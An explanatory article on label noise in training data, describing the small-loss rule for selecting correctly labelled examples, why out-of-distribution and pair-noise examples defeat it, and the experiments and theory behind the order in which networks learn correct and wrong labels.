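# The small-loss rule for finding clean training examples, and why out-of-distribution examples defeat it

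## What label noise is and what the small-loss rule does

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a machine-learning system's training data. In the usual setting, classification, a person or program has labelled each training example (most often a picture) with one class from a fixed list, and some of those labels are wrong. Neural networks can fit the wrong labels along with the right ones, and a network that has done so makes more mistakes on new pictures. Many training methods therefore try to pick out the correctly labelled examples and learn mainly from those. Most often they use the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's current prediction fits an example's label, and treat the examples with the lowest loss as correctly labelled. This is the small-loss rule. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) calls it the "small-loss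 trick", and other authors call it the "small-loss criterion".

### From picture to loss

A classifier takes an input and returns one class from the list. A neural network does this by first computing a raw score for each class, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. With c classes and scores s₁ to s_c, the probability of class i is

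p_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_c)).

For instance, scores of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The probabilities are always positive and add up to one (these add up to 0.99 because they are rounded). The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

The cross-entropy loss of an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the given label, meaning the label that the example carries in the training set, right or wrong:

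loss = −ln(p of the given label).

The loss is 0.105 if the network assigns probability 0.9 to the given label, and 4.6 if it assigns 0.01. Training lowers the average loss in many small steps, each computed on a small random batch of examples. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch.

Some examples influence these steps more than others. Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025) show in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* that the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of the given class has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. The derivative therefore has size 0.99 when p is 0.01 and 0.1 when p is 0.9, about ten times less. This is useful when all the labels are right, because training concentrates on the examples the network still gets wrong, but when some labels are wrong, the largest derivatives go to the examples whose labels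 the network rightly gives a low probability.

### Where wrong labels come from

Careful labelling by experts is slow and expensive, so people who build large datasets look for cheaper sources of labels. One is crowd work, in which non-experts label pictures for small payments on a platform such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Another is web search, in which the builder searches for a class name and gives every picture returned that name as its label. Builders can also take labels from the text around a picture. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) describes how this was done for Clothing1M, a set of about a million pictures from shopping websites. If the text next to a picture contained exactly one of fourteen class names, such as "hoodie" or "shawl", that name became the label. Otherwise, the builders discarded the picture.

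Software also produces labels directly. CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, has labels that a program extracted from radiologists' written reports. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats those labels as noisy and takes the majority vote of five radiologists as the truth. More recently, developers have commonly used large language models to label training data for detectors that spot false statements in machine-written answers. The language model judges whether each answer agrees with its source text. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reproduces this practice as one of its types of label noise. Expert labels can be wrong too, because an early melanoma can look like a harmless mole and dermatologists disagree about such cases. Song and colleagues cite estimates that 8.0% to 38.5% of labels in real datasets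 are wrong.

*EvidentialMix* (Sachdeva, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2020) shows the results of an image search for "wolf", meant to supply pictures for a classifier that separates wolves from dogs. Some of the results are dogs and some are neither wolves nor dogs, so labelling them all "wolf" produces two kinds of wrong label. We can add a third class, "cat", and consider four hypothetical pictures labelled "wolf".

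The first is a clear photograph of a wolf, and its label is correct. The second is a husky. Its label is wrong, but its true class, dog, is one of the three classes, so this is closed-set noise. The third is a football club's badge with a wolf's head on it. Its true class is none of the three, which makes it an out-of-distribution (OOD) example. Having such examples in a training set is called open-set noise. The fourth shows a real wolf, far off and half hidden by snow. Its label is correct, but the picture is hard for the network to classify and has a high loss, so it is a difficult clean example.

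The distinction between closed-set and open-set noise goes back to *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which pointed out that earlier methods implicitly assumed the true class was always one of the dataset's classes. Later papers, including *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2025), use "open-set" and "out-of-distribution" for the same examples. Elsewhere in machine learning, "out-of-distribution" more often describes strange inputs given to a classifier after training, but here the strange inputs are in the training set and have labels.

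Whether an example is OOD depends on the list of classes as well as on the picture. A coyote labelled "wolf" is OOD when the classes are wolf, dog and cat. In ANIMAL-10N, a set of search-engine pictures that Li and Zhu describe, wolf and coyote are both classes, so the same mislabelled picture would be closed-set noise.

### Patterns of wrong labels

To study closed-set noise in controlled experiments, researchers take a clean dataset and corrupt its labels according to a transition matrix T, whose entry T_ij is the probability that an example of class i is labelled j. Each row adds up to one, and the diagonal entry T_ii is the share of class i that keeps its correct label. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) uses such a matrix to correct the loss.

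With symmetric noise at rate τ, a label stays correct with probability 1 − τ and flips to each of the other c − 1 classes with probability τ/(c − 1). At τ = 0.4 in the three-class case, 60% of the dogs stay "dog", 20% become "wolf" and 20% become "cat". With asymmetric noise, some flips are more likely than others, usually those between classes that look alike, so the split might be 60% "dog", 30% "wolf" and 10% "cat". Pair noise is the extreme case, where all the flipped labels of a class go to one other class, so 60% of the dogs stay "dog" and 40% become "wolf".

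The noise rate alone is a poor guide to how hard a noise pattern makes learning. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) compares two cases with five classes. Under symmetric noise at 50%, half the examples of a class are labeled correctly and each wrong label appears on 12.5% of them, so the correct label leads by 37.5 points. Pair noise at 45% produces fewer wrong labels, but they all name the same class, so the correct label leads by only 10 points, 55 to 45.

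The names of noise patterns also vary between papers. Co-teaching's "pair flipping" gives mislabeled examples of each class the label of the next class on the list. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) calls that pattern "asymmetric-next" and uses "asymmetric-pair" for a pattern that divides the classes into separate pairs. Some recipes for symmetric noise allow the random label to be the true class, a variant that Li and Zhu list separately. With ten classes and a nominal noise rate of 50%, this variant makes only 45% of the labels wrong.

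A single transition matrix describes label errors that depend only on the class. It gives the clear wolf and the wolf in the snow the same chance of a wrong label, although people are more likely to mislabel the wolf in the snow. The matrix also has one row for each class on the list, so it has no row for the football badge, and open-set noise needs a separate method.

### The rule, and two kinds of confidence

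In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) summarise the rule as selecting the examples on which a partly trained network has small loss, then updating the network on those examples. "Small" can mean a fixed share of each batch with the lowest loss, or every example with a loss below a cutoff.

The loss is minus the logarithm of the network's confidence in the given label, which is the probability it assigns to that label. Ranking examples from low loss to high is therefore the same as ranking them from high confidence to low. For example, a loss cutoff of 0.5 selects the examples with a confidence above about 0.61. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) call this quantity "self-confidence" in *Confident Learning* and treat a low value as a heuristic sign of a label error.

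It is easy to confuse this with the network's top confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class, whether or not that class is the given label. In everyday speech a "confident" network is one with a high top confidence. The small-loss rule does not look at that number. Here are three of the pictures labelled "wolf", with probabilities made up for the purpose:

| Picture | wolf | dog | cat | Loss | Top confidence |
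|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear wolf | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.105 | 0.90 |
| Husky | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 3.91 | 0.97 |
| Wolf in the snow | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

The husky has the highest top confidence of the three and also the highest loss, because the network assigns nearly all its probability to "dog" and the given label is "wolf". The small-loss rule therefore ranks it last. A method that selected by top confidence and then trained on the given labels would select the husky first and train the network to classify it as a wolf.

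The top confidence and the probability of the given label are equal whenever the network's prediction matches that label. Otherwise, the given label can have at most the probability left over from the top class. If the top confidence is 0.97, the given label either has that probability, for a loss of 0.03, or has a probability of at most 0.03, for a loss of at least 3.5. A very high top confidence therefore means that the loss is either very low or very high, but does not determine which. Entropy, a common measure of how spread out the probabilities are, cannot distinguish these cases either, because it does not depend on the given label. Li, Zheng and colleagues fix this by giving the entropy a plus sign when the prediction and label agree and a minus sign when they disagree.

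Dang and colleagues describe a score called the normalized margin, which combines the two kinds of confidence. It is the confidence in the given label minus the highest probability among the other classes. The margin is positive exactly when the network predicts the given label. It is 0.82 for the clear wolf, −0.95 for the husky and −0.30 for the wolf in the snow.

The wolf in the snow shows the rule's most common weakness. Its loss lies between the other two, where a real dataset also has many mislabelled pictures. According to *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a strict cutoff leaves out many difficult clean examples, while a lenient one lets them in together with mislabelled examples. The mislabelled examples lower the selection precision, which is the share of selected examples that are correctly labelled.

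### What methods do with the high-loss examples

The simplest option is to drop the unselected examples, as Co-teaching does, so that only the selected ones update the network. This protects the network from the husky's wrong label, but it also discards the wolf in the snow and the husky image, which is still a good picture of a dog.

A softer option is to keep every example but multiply the loss of the suspicious ones by a weight below one. Wang and colleagues do this, though they measure suspicion by how isolated an example is in the network's internal features, not by its loss. They don't set the weight to zero because some of the suspicious examples are correctly labelled pictures near the border between two classes, and the network learns a good deal from those.

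The most ambitious option is to relabel. Song and colleagues describe a common form, which they call label refurbishment, in which the training target becomes a mixture:

new target = α × given label + (1 − α) × network's prediction.

With α = 0.2 the husky's target changes from "wolf" to 0.2 wolf and 0.8 dog, which is close to the truth. Other methods discard the given label of a high-loss example, keep the picture, and guess a new label from the network's predictions. Relabelling recovers the most data when the predictions are right. But in the third row of the table, the network predicts "dog" for the wolf in the snow, so the same formula turns a correct label into a mostly wrong one. The network then trains on its own mistake, and Song and colleagues warn that such errors accumulate.

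### The assumptions behind the rule

Han and colleagues point out that the loss carries information about labels only if the network already classifies images reasonably well. An untrained network gives each of three classes a probability of about one third, so every loss is close to 1.10 and the ranking is arbitrary. Methods therefore begin with a warm-up, a few epochs of training on all the data before any selection. Too much training on all the data also makes the loss less informative. Once the network has fitted the husky's wrong label and gives "wolf" a probability of 0.95, the husky's loss is 0.05 and the rule treats it as clean. The rule depends on a useful period between these two stages, which exists because networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones.

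That tendency depends on the wrong labels being inconsistent. Pan and colleagues explain that correctly labelled pictures of a class share visual patterns, so their training steps change the network in similar directions and reinforce one another, while scattered wrong labels have no common direction. If most of the wrong labels repeat the same mistake, this advantage shrinks. It disappears under pair noise above 50%, where, for example, most dogs are labelled "wolf". Han and colleagues note that nobody can learn the right answer from such data without additional assumptions. A milder version could arise in a web search. If the query "wolf" kept returning huskies that looked alike, their shared label would be wrong but consistent, and their loss could fall along with that of the real wolves.

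The remaining assumption is that every example's true class is on the list. The softmax probabilities for wolf, dog and cat add up to one, and there is no output for "none of these", so the network must divide its probability for the football badge among the three animals. If "wolf" gets most of it, the loss is low and the rule selects the badge as correctly labelled, although no label on the list is correct. If "wolf" gets little, the loss is high, and relabelling replaces one wrong animal with another. Sachdeva and colleagues make this objection to relabelling methods. Down-weighting suits the badge better, but they object that it wastes the husky, which is still useful once correctly labelled.

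A method has to tell the two pictures apart to treat both properly, and it cannot do so from a high loss alone. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* that difficult clean examples, closed-set noise and OOD examples can all produce high losses.

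## Experiments on the order in which networks learn correct and wrong labels

The small-loss rule needs a period in training when the network gives correct labels high probability and wrong labels low probability. Evidence for such a period came from research on why very large networks do well on new data even though they have enough weights to store their whole training set.

### Fitting labels that mean nothing

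In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in a dataset with a random one and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. Most of their tests used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes. Although the random labels had no relation to the pictures, a small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the training set. It scored 9.78% on test pictures, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels, it also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test. On ImageNet, a set of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

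A network that trains for long enough can therefore give any label a low loss, even a random one. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only part of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, but training took longer as the corrupted share grew.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the pictures with random pixels. These images are an extreme kind of OOD example, since they belong to none of the ten classes. The networks began to fit their labels sooner than they began to fit random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random-pixel images are easier to separate because they differ from one another more than photographs of the same class do. OOD images are therefore not necessarily hard to fit, although every training image in this experiment was OOD.

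### Simple patterns first

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, asked whether networks learn real data the way they learn noise. They trained a network for one epoch, repeated this 100 times with new starting weights and a new order of examples, and counted how often the network misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time. With random pixels, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce. Arpit and colleagues conjecture that the easy examples follow simple patterns that a network reliably learns in its first epoch. The examples it usually misclassified correspond to the difficult clean examples that the small-loss rule tends to leave out.

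Arpit and colleagues then gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples in CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. Accuracy on correctly labelled validation images peaked before the network had fitted the whole training set, then fell as it fitted the rest. They concluded that networks learn simple, general patterns before they fit noise. *ChronoSelect* (2025), which presents a selection method, still traces the small-loss rule to this result, calling the rule the "small-loss hypothesis". The evidence was indirect because Arpit and colleagues measured overall accuracy and did not track the wrongly labelled examples separately.

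### Following the wrongly labelled examples

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and trained a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network. In the first phase, which they call early learning, the network predicted the true class of many wrongly labelled pictures, although it was never given their true labels. In the second phase, which they call memorisation, it switched to the wrong labels. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) describes the same two stages. The share of wrongly labelled examples on which the prediction matches the wrong label first drops to zero and then climbs.

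When a ResNet-18 is trained on CIFAR-100 with 20% or 40% symmetric label noise, the average loss of the correctly labelled examples falls steadily from the start, while that of the wrongly labelled examples falls only in a later phase. With 40% noise, test accuracy reaches 63.0% during training but ends at 47.6%.

The most detailed timings come from Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on MNIST for 200 epochs, choosing each wrong label with equal probability from the nine incorrect digits. The table gives averages over ten runs. A wrong label counts as memorised when the network predicts it.

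| Share of labels that are wrong | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch when 10% of wrong labels are memorised | Epoch when 50% are memorised | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, with 40% of the labels wrong, the network predicted the true digit for 95.7% of the wrongly labelled images and the wrong label for at most 3%.

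### Why correct labels come first

Pan and colleagues give the usual explanation, that correct labels reinforce one another and scattered wrong labels do not. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) adds that the inconsistent pushes from wrong labels can cancel out early in training.

A small calculation shows how this works. In the three-class problem (wolf, dog, cat) with 40% symmetric noise, suppose 100 pictures of dogs have 60 "dog" labels, 20 "wolf" and 20 "cat". An untrained network gives each class a probability of one third. For each picture, training pushes up the score of the given label with strength 1 − p and pushes down the score of every other class with strength p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. The "dog" score gets an upward push of 60 × 2/3 = 40 and a downward push of 40 × 1/3 ≈ 13, so it rises. The "wolf" and "cat" scores each get about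 13 up and 27 down, so they fall. Because the network uses the same weights for every picture, the features the dogs share come to favour "dog" for all 100, including the 40 with wrong labels.

If the network could use only the features that all the dogs share, its predictions would settle at probabilities of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.2 for each of the others, where the pushes from the correct and wrong labels balance. The correctly labelled dogs would then have a loss of 0.51 and the wrongly labelled ones a loss of 1.61, a gap that the small-loss rule can use. To lower the loss further, the network has to use whatever distinguishes one picture from another, such as a particular background, and doing this separately for each wrong label takes longer. With pair noise at 45%, the probabilities would settle at 0.55 and 0.45, giving losses of 0.60 and 0.80, so the gap is much smaller to begin with.

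Liu and colleagues proved that the same sequence occurs in a far simpler system, a linear classifier with no hidden layers. Their data are two clouds of points, one per class, with nearly as many dimensions as points, and some of the labels are random. At first the correctly labelled majority sets the direction of learning, and the classifier gets better at predicting the true classes of the wrongly labelled points. As it fits the correct labels, their contribution to the gradient shrinks, because 1 − p shrinks, while the contribution of the wrong labels grows. Eventually the wrong labels dominate, and the classifier memorises all of them. So this order doesn't require hidden layers. The proof concerns the direction of learning, though, and does not establish that every correctly labelled example has a lower loss than every mislabelled one.

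### The selection window

Selecting by loss can therefore work only after the network has learned the general patterns and before it starts to memorise. In Baygorrea and Gomes's runs, the network learns the general patterns within a few epochs and starts to memorise at around epoch 10 to 12. Because of this, Han and colleagues designed Co-teaching to keep nearly every example at first and drop a growing share over the first ten epochs, so that it is already discarding most of the high-loss examples when memorisation would begin.

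The number of epochs before a network starts to fit wrong labels varies, so a fixed setting of ten may not suit every case. Arpit and colleagues found that networks with more hidden units fit noise in fewer epochs, and that larger datasets take longer to memorise. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, slowed the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

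The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, probably matters too. In the CIFAR-100 runs above, memorisation began at about step 21,000 of 39,000, shortly after the schedule cut the learning rate tenfold at step 20,000. But those runs all used the same schedule, so they can't show that the cut was the cause.

Raising the share of random wrong labels hardly changes when memorisation starts, as the table shows, but changing their pattern has a larger effect. Baygorrea and Gomes also tested pair noise, in which each mislabelled digit gets the label of the next digit. With 40% of the labels wrong, the network predicted the wrong label for 21% of the mislabelled images after just one epoch. Nearly all of this happened because the network had learned the labelling mistake as a general pattern. It predicted the next digit for part of each class, whether or not the individual image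 was mislabelled, which by itself would produce 19.4%. Even after a correction for this effect, the network memorises 10% of the wrong labels sooner when there is more noise, after 6.9 epochs at 40% noise compared with 9.7 at 10%. Whether the network has learned the general pattern or memorised individual labels makes little difference to the small-loss rule, because a wrong label that the network predicts has a fairly low loss either way.

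In practice nobody knows which labels are wrong, so Baygorrea and Gomes tried several ways to find the window without that information. One is to hold back some examples with their noisy labels and stop training when accuracy on those labels peaks. With 5,000 such examples, test accuracy was at most 0.8 percentage points below that of the best epoch. Another, called Label Wave, counts how many training examples change their predicted class from one epoch to the next and stops when the count first reaches a low point. Its best version was at most 1.1 points below the best epoch, while training to the end was between 12 and 66 points below. These figures are for random flips on MNIST, with between 20% and 80% of the labels wrong.

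Liu and colleagues instead tried to extend the period before the network fits the wrong labels. Their method adds a term to the loss that draws each prediction towards the network's earlier predictions for that example. The term strengthens the gradient from correctly labelled examples after the network has fitted them and cancels much of the gradient from wrongly labelled ones.

### Exceptions, and larger models

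Han and colleagues wrote that the order does not change with the network's architecture or the training algorithm. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found an exception. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 (like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours) and replaced some answers with random ones. They computed every update on the whole training set, whereas most experiments use small batches. In the first epochs, the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the correct ones. This held for all four training algorithms they tried, and a similar order appeared on MNIST. They explain that when every update uses every example, a wrong label can affect the update more than a correct one.

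This finding may conflict less with the earlier work than it seems. In the later experiments, each epoch is a single update, and the close-up of the arithmetic task covers the first 200 updates. Baygorrea and Gomes's network makes about 235 updates in its first epoch, and they measured it only at the start and end of each epoch, so they would have missed a reversal this short. If the reversal is as brief in image classifiers, it would fall within the warm-up period of most selection methods.

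Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found the usual order, correct answers before wrong ones, in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained the networks from scratch on four-digit addition with 5% wrong answers and scored the first digit of each answer. By step 4,000 the model gave the correct digit for nearly all the sums with wrong training answers, and after step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong ones. Even after the model had memorised the wrong answers, the researchers could still read the correct digit from the layer before the last in about half of these cases. The small-loss rule cannot use that information because the loss depends only on the final output. Du and colleagues note that the order is not universal. In grokking, a network memorises its training set first and learns the general rule much later.

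There is less evidence on the order in which pretrained models learn correct and wrong labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reviews earlier work by Tänzer and colleagues, in which BERT, a pretrained language model, went through three phases when fine-tuned on noisy labels: fitting, settling and memorisation. The middle phase corresponds to the selection window. The 2026 experiments compared the accuracy, internal representations and attention patterns of models fine-tuned on clean and noisy data, but did not track which labels a model fitted first. In a two-class sentiment task, flipping 20% of the labels lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 91.3% to 90.7% and Qwen2's from 94.4% to 90.7%. Flipping 40% lowered them to 75.5% and 57.7%. Llama-2, the largest of the three, still reached 85.1% with 40% flipped, though its results were erratic, and it did better with 30% flipped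 than with none. Pretraining therefore does not stop a model from fitting wrong labels, at least when nearly half are wrong.

### What random flips leave out

Nearly all of these experiments flipped labels at random, which makes the wrong labels inconsistent, whereas a web search for "wolf" consistently mislabels the huskies it returns. If the 40 wrongly labelled dogs in the calculation were every husky in the set, each labelled "wolf", the noise rate would still be 40% among dogs but 100% among huskies, and their loss might not set them apart from the real wolves at any epoch.

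People and search engines make these mistakes because the pictures look alike. The same review reports that BERT's accuracy held up well under random flips but fell much more when the errors depended on the text, as real ones do. Experiments with random flips therefore show the learning order under favourable conditions, and the order on web pictures has to be measured separately. These experiments also leave out photographs of things that belong to none of the classes. Zhang and Arpit came closest with random pixels, but those don't resemble any object, whereas a coyote in a folder of wolves looks much like the pictures around it.

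## Theory: when correctly labelled examples have the lower loss

In the experiments on learning order, there was a gap between the losses of correct and wrong labels, but the results do not show which noise patterns produce a gap or how wide it should be. Gui and colleagues derive both from the transition matrix T. They assume that every picture has one true class on the list and that its chance of getting each label depends only on that class. Their ideal network has the lowest average loss over an unlimited supply of noisily labelled pictures. Memorising individual labels would not lower that loss, so the network does best by learning how often each label occurs for each true class.

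### What the ideal network learns

If a picture's true class is i and a classifier returns class j, the classifier agrees with the noisy label with probability T_ij. It agrees most often when it returns the class with the largest entry in row i. If T_ii is the largest entry of its row for every class i, that class is always the true one, so no classifier agrees with the noisy labels more often than one that is always right (Lemma 1).

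Lemma 2 extends this to networks trained with cross-entropy loss. For pictures of true class i, the average loss is −(T_i1 ln p_1 + … + T_ic ln p_c), where p_j is the probability that the network gives class j. This sum is smallest when each p_j equals T_ij. For the dogs under 40% symmetric noise, these probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, as in the earlier calculation. The ideal network's top class is the true class if and only if T_ii is the largest entry in the row. Under 55% pair noise, the ideal network would therefore misclassify every picture.

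### From the right class to the right ranking

A network can classify every picture correctly and still rank the pictures badly by loss. For a picture with the given label y, the ideal network's confidence in that label is T_yy if the label is correct and T_ky if the true class is a different class k. The small-loss rule therefore depends on two entries in the same column of T, whereas the lemmas are about rows.

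Suppose that 55% of wolves are labelled "wolf" and 45% "dog", that 40% of dogs are labelled "dog", 30% "wolf" and 30% "cat", and that all cats are labelled correctly. The correct label is the most common one in every class, so the ideal network classifies everything correctly. But among the pictures labelled "dog", the real dogs have a loss of −ln 0.40 = 0.92 and the wolves a loss of −ln 0.45 = 0.80, so the small-loss rule would select the wolves first.

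Theorem 1 requires T_ii to be larger than every other entry in both its row and its column. Under this condition, the ideal network gives every correctly labelled example a lower loss than every mislabelled example with the same given label.

A real network only approximates these probabilities. Let ε be the largest difference between its probabilities and the ideal ones, over all pictures and classes. The network's confidence in a label y is then at least T_yy − ε when the label is correct, and at most T_ky + ε when the true class is k instead. Correctly labelled examples still have the lower loss as long as ε is less than half of T_yy − T_ky (Theorem 2). The table applies the formulas to ten classes.

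| Noise pattern | Ideal loss, correct label | Ideal loss, wrong label | Tolerated error ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 50% | 0.69 | 2.89 | 0.22 |
| Symmetric, 80% | 1.61 | 2.42 | 0.06 |
| Pair, 45% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Pair, 55% | 0.80 | 0.60 | none |

This explains why pair noise is harder to filter than symmetric noise, even when fewer labels are wrong. Under 50% symmetric noise, a network whose probabilities are off by up to 0.1 still gives wrong labels a loss at least 0.94 higher than correct ones. Under 45% pair noise, the same error can give a wrong label a lower loss than a correct one. The ordering of the losses is about as sensitive to error under 80% symmetric noise as under 45% pair noise.

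Since ε is the largest error on any picture, a real network will rarely meet the bound on every picture. Gui and colleagues expect it to hold for part of the data after warm-up, which would be enough to select a small clean subset.

Theorem 2 also stops applying once the network memorises wrong labels. Under 50% symmetric noise, the ideal network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.056. A network that gives it 0.95 has an error of 0.89, four times the theorem's limit. The theorem does not establish whether training ever brings a network close enough to the ideal one before it memorises.

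*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* studies a simple case, a two-layer network and two classes with fewer than half of the labels flipped at random. Each input has one part that depends on the class and one part that is random. The paper proves that at the end of the first stage of training, every correctly labelled example has a loss of at most ln 2 (about 0.69) and every mislabelled one has a loss of at least ln 2. With two classes, the loss is ln 2 when the network gives the label a probability of one half, so at the end of this stage the network predicts the true class of every training example. The proof assumes that inputs have far more dimensions than there are examples. It gives no practical way to compute when the first stage ends, and the paper suggests stopping when validation accuracy peaks.

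### What happens when the condition fails

Gui and colleagues tested the condition on CIFAR-10. They trained a 32-layer network for 120 epochs under three noise patterns at rates from 0.3 to 0.6, and averaged each example's loss over the epochs. One pattern was "uniform" noise, the variant of symmetric noise in which the random label can be the true one. It meets the condition at any rate below 1, and the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled examples were fairly well separated at all four rates tested.

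Pair noise meets the condition only at rates below 0.5. At 0.3 and 0.4, correct labels generally had lower loss than wrong ones, though the two groups were less distinct. At 0.5 and 0.6, many wrong labels had lower loss than correct ones. The "structured" noise is asymmetric: for example, some trucks are labelled "automobile", some cats "dog" and some dogs "cat". At rates of 0.5 and above, the condition fails for some classes, and some wrong labels again had lower loss than correct ones.

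Nobody can measure how far a real network is from the ideal one, so Gui and colleagues varied the amount of training data, assuming that more data brings the network closer to the ideal. Using all of the training set instead of a quarter widened the loss gap and raised the selection precision, as Theorem 2 would predict. This is weaker evidence than the test of the condition, because networks also take longer to memorise larger training sets, which would widen the gap too.

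### Ranking class by class

Theorem 1 compares only examples with the same given label. Suppose all wolves are labelled correctly, 45% of dogs are labelled "wolf", and cats are labelled "cat" 40% of the time, "wolf" 30% and "dog" 30%. Every class meets the condition. But a dog labelled "wolf" has an ideal loss of 0.80, while a correctly labelled cat has an ideal loss of 0.92, so a single ranking of all the pictures by loss would put the mislabelled dogs ahead of the correctly labelled cats. Gui and colleagues therefore rank the examples of each given label separately.

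In their experiments, the average losses did differ between classes, most of all under structured noise. Unequal class sizes have a similar effect. *Learning from Long-Tailed Noisy Data with Sample Selection and Balanced Loss* (2022) found that mislabelled examples of one class had lower losses than clean examples of another.

Northcutt and colleagues had earlier built the same idea into confident learning, their method for finding label errors. Each class's cutoff is the network's average confidence in that class over the examples labelled with it, so a class the network is overconfident about gets a higher cutoff. If the network's probability of "dog" for a picture labelled "wolf" reaches the cutoff for "dog", the method counts the picture as a dog. If a picture reaches several cutoffs, the method picks the class with the highest probability. Northcutt and colleagues proved that with ideal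 probabilities, and with the same condition on rows and columns, the method finds exactly the mislabelled examples. This still holds when the probabilities have errors, as long as each probability stays on the right side of its cutoff.

### Averaging over epochs

Gui and colleagues also found that the loss of a single example fluctuates a lot from one epoch to the next, so they rank examples by their mean loss over all epochs. Averaging should also help against memorisation, because when the network fits a wrong label late in training, the mean still includes the high losses from early epochs, unlike the loss at a single late epoch. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) measured the effect of memorisation on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise that depended on the picture. At one cutoff, selection by loss had an F-score of 0.49 after 10 epochs and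 0.29 after 60. The F-score combines precision with the share of the sought examples found. *CTRL* (2022) uses the whole loss curve instead of its mean, and sorts examples into two clusters by the curve's shape.

The next table gives the selection precision that Gui and colleagues measured for the two changes. The second column is the precision of picking examples at random, calculated from the noise rates. In Co-teaching, the comparison method, two networks select low-loss examples for each other from every batch.

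| Dataset and noise | Random choice | Co-teaching | Mean loss | Mean loss, class by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform, rate 0.5 | 55% | 92.3% | 94.6% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, pair, rate 0.4 | 60% | 81.4% | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10, structured, rate 0.4 | 80% | 90.6% | 92.0% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform, rate 0.8 | 21% | 33.4% | 65.1% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-100, pair, rate 0.4 | 60% | 65.2% | 68.8% | 69.7% |

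Ranking class by class added three points under structured noise and at most one point elsewhere. This fits the theory, because uniform and pair noise treat all classes alike, which makes ideal losses comparable across classes. The mean loss did better than Co-teaching in every row, though the two methods differ in more than the averaging. Under pair noise on CIFAR-100, even the best version was only ten points better than random selection.

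Because the ranking is imperfect, Gui and colleagues select fewer examples than they believe to be clean. If 40% of a class's labels are wrong, they by default take the 52% of its examples with the lowest mean loss, not 60%. They then train a new network on the selected examples. Under 40% pair noise on CIFAR-10, this network reached 86.7% test accuracy at its best epoch, compared with 78.2% for Co-teaching. A version that also trains on the unselected examples with guessed labels reached 89.3%, and 90.8% with a stricter selection.

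The advantage was smaller on real web data. On 50 classes of WebVision, a set of pictures collected through image searches, the new network reached 65.6%, Co-teaching 63.6% and ordinary training 58.2%. In the CIFAR experiments, Gui and colleagues supplied the true noise rates, which a user would have to estimate.

### When a high loss has another cause

*Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2021) points out that an example can have a high loss because its label is wrong or because the network has hardly trained on examples like it. Selecting by loss worsens the second problem, since the network can't learn from an example that the rule leaves out early. The paper's method is designed to tell the two cases apart by training on such examples and checking whether their loss then drops.

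The method first averages the loss over recent epochs while limiting the effect of outliers. One version replaces each loss ℓ by ln(1 + ℓ + ℓ²/2), which turns 0.5 into 0.49 but 5 into 2.92. The method then subtracts from this average a bonus that is larger for examples the network has selected less often. With a window of five epochs and σ² = 0.1, the bonus is about 0.10 for an example selected all five times and 0.56 for one selected once. The bonus has to stay small because it also favours mislabelled examples that the network rightly left out.

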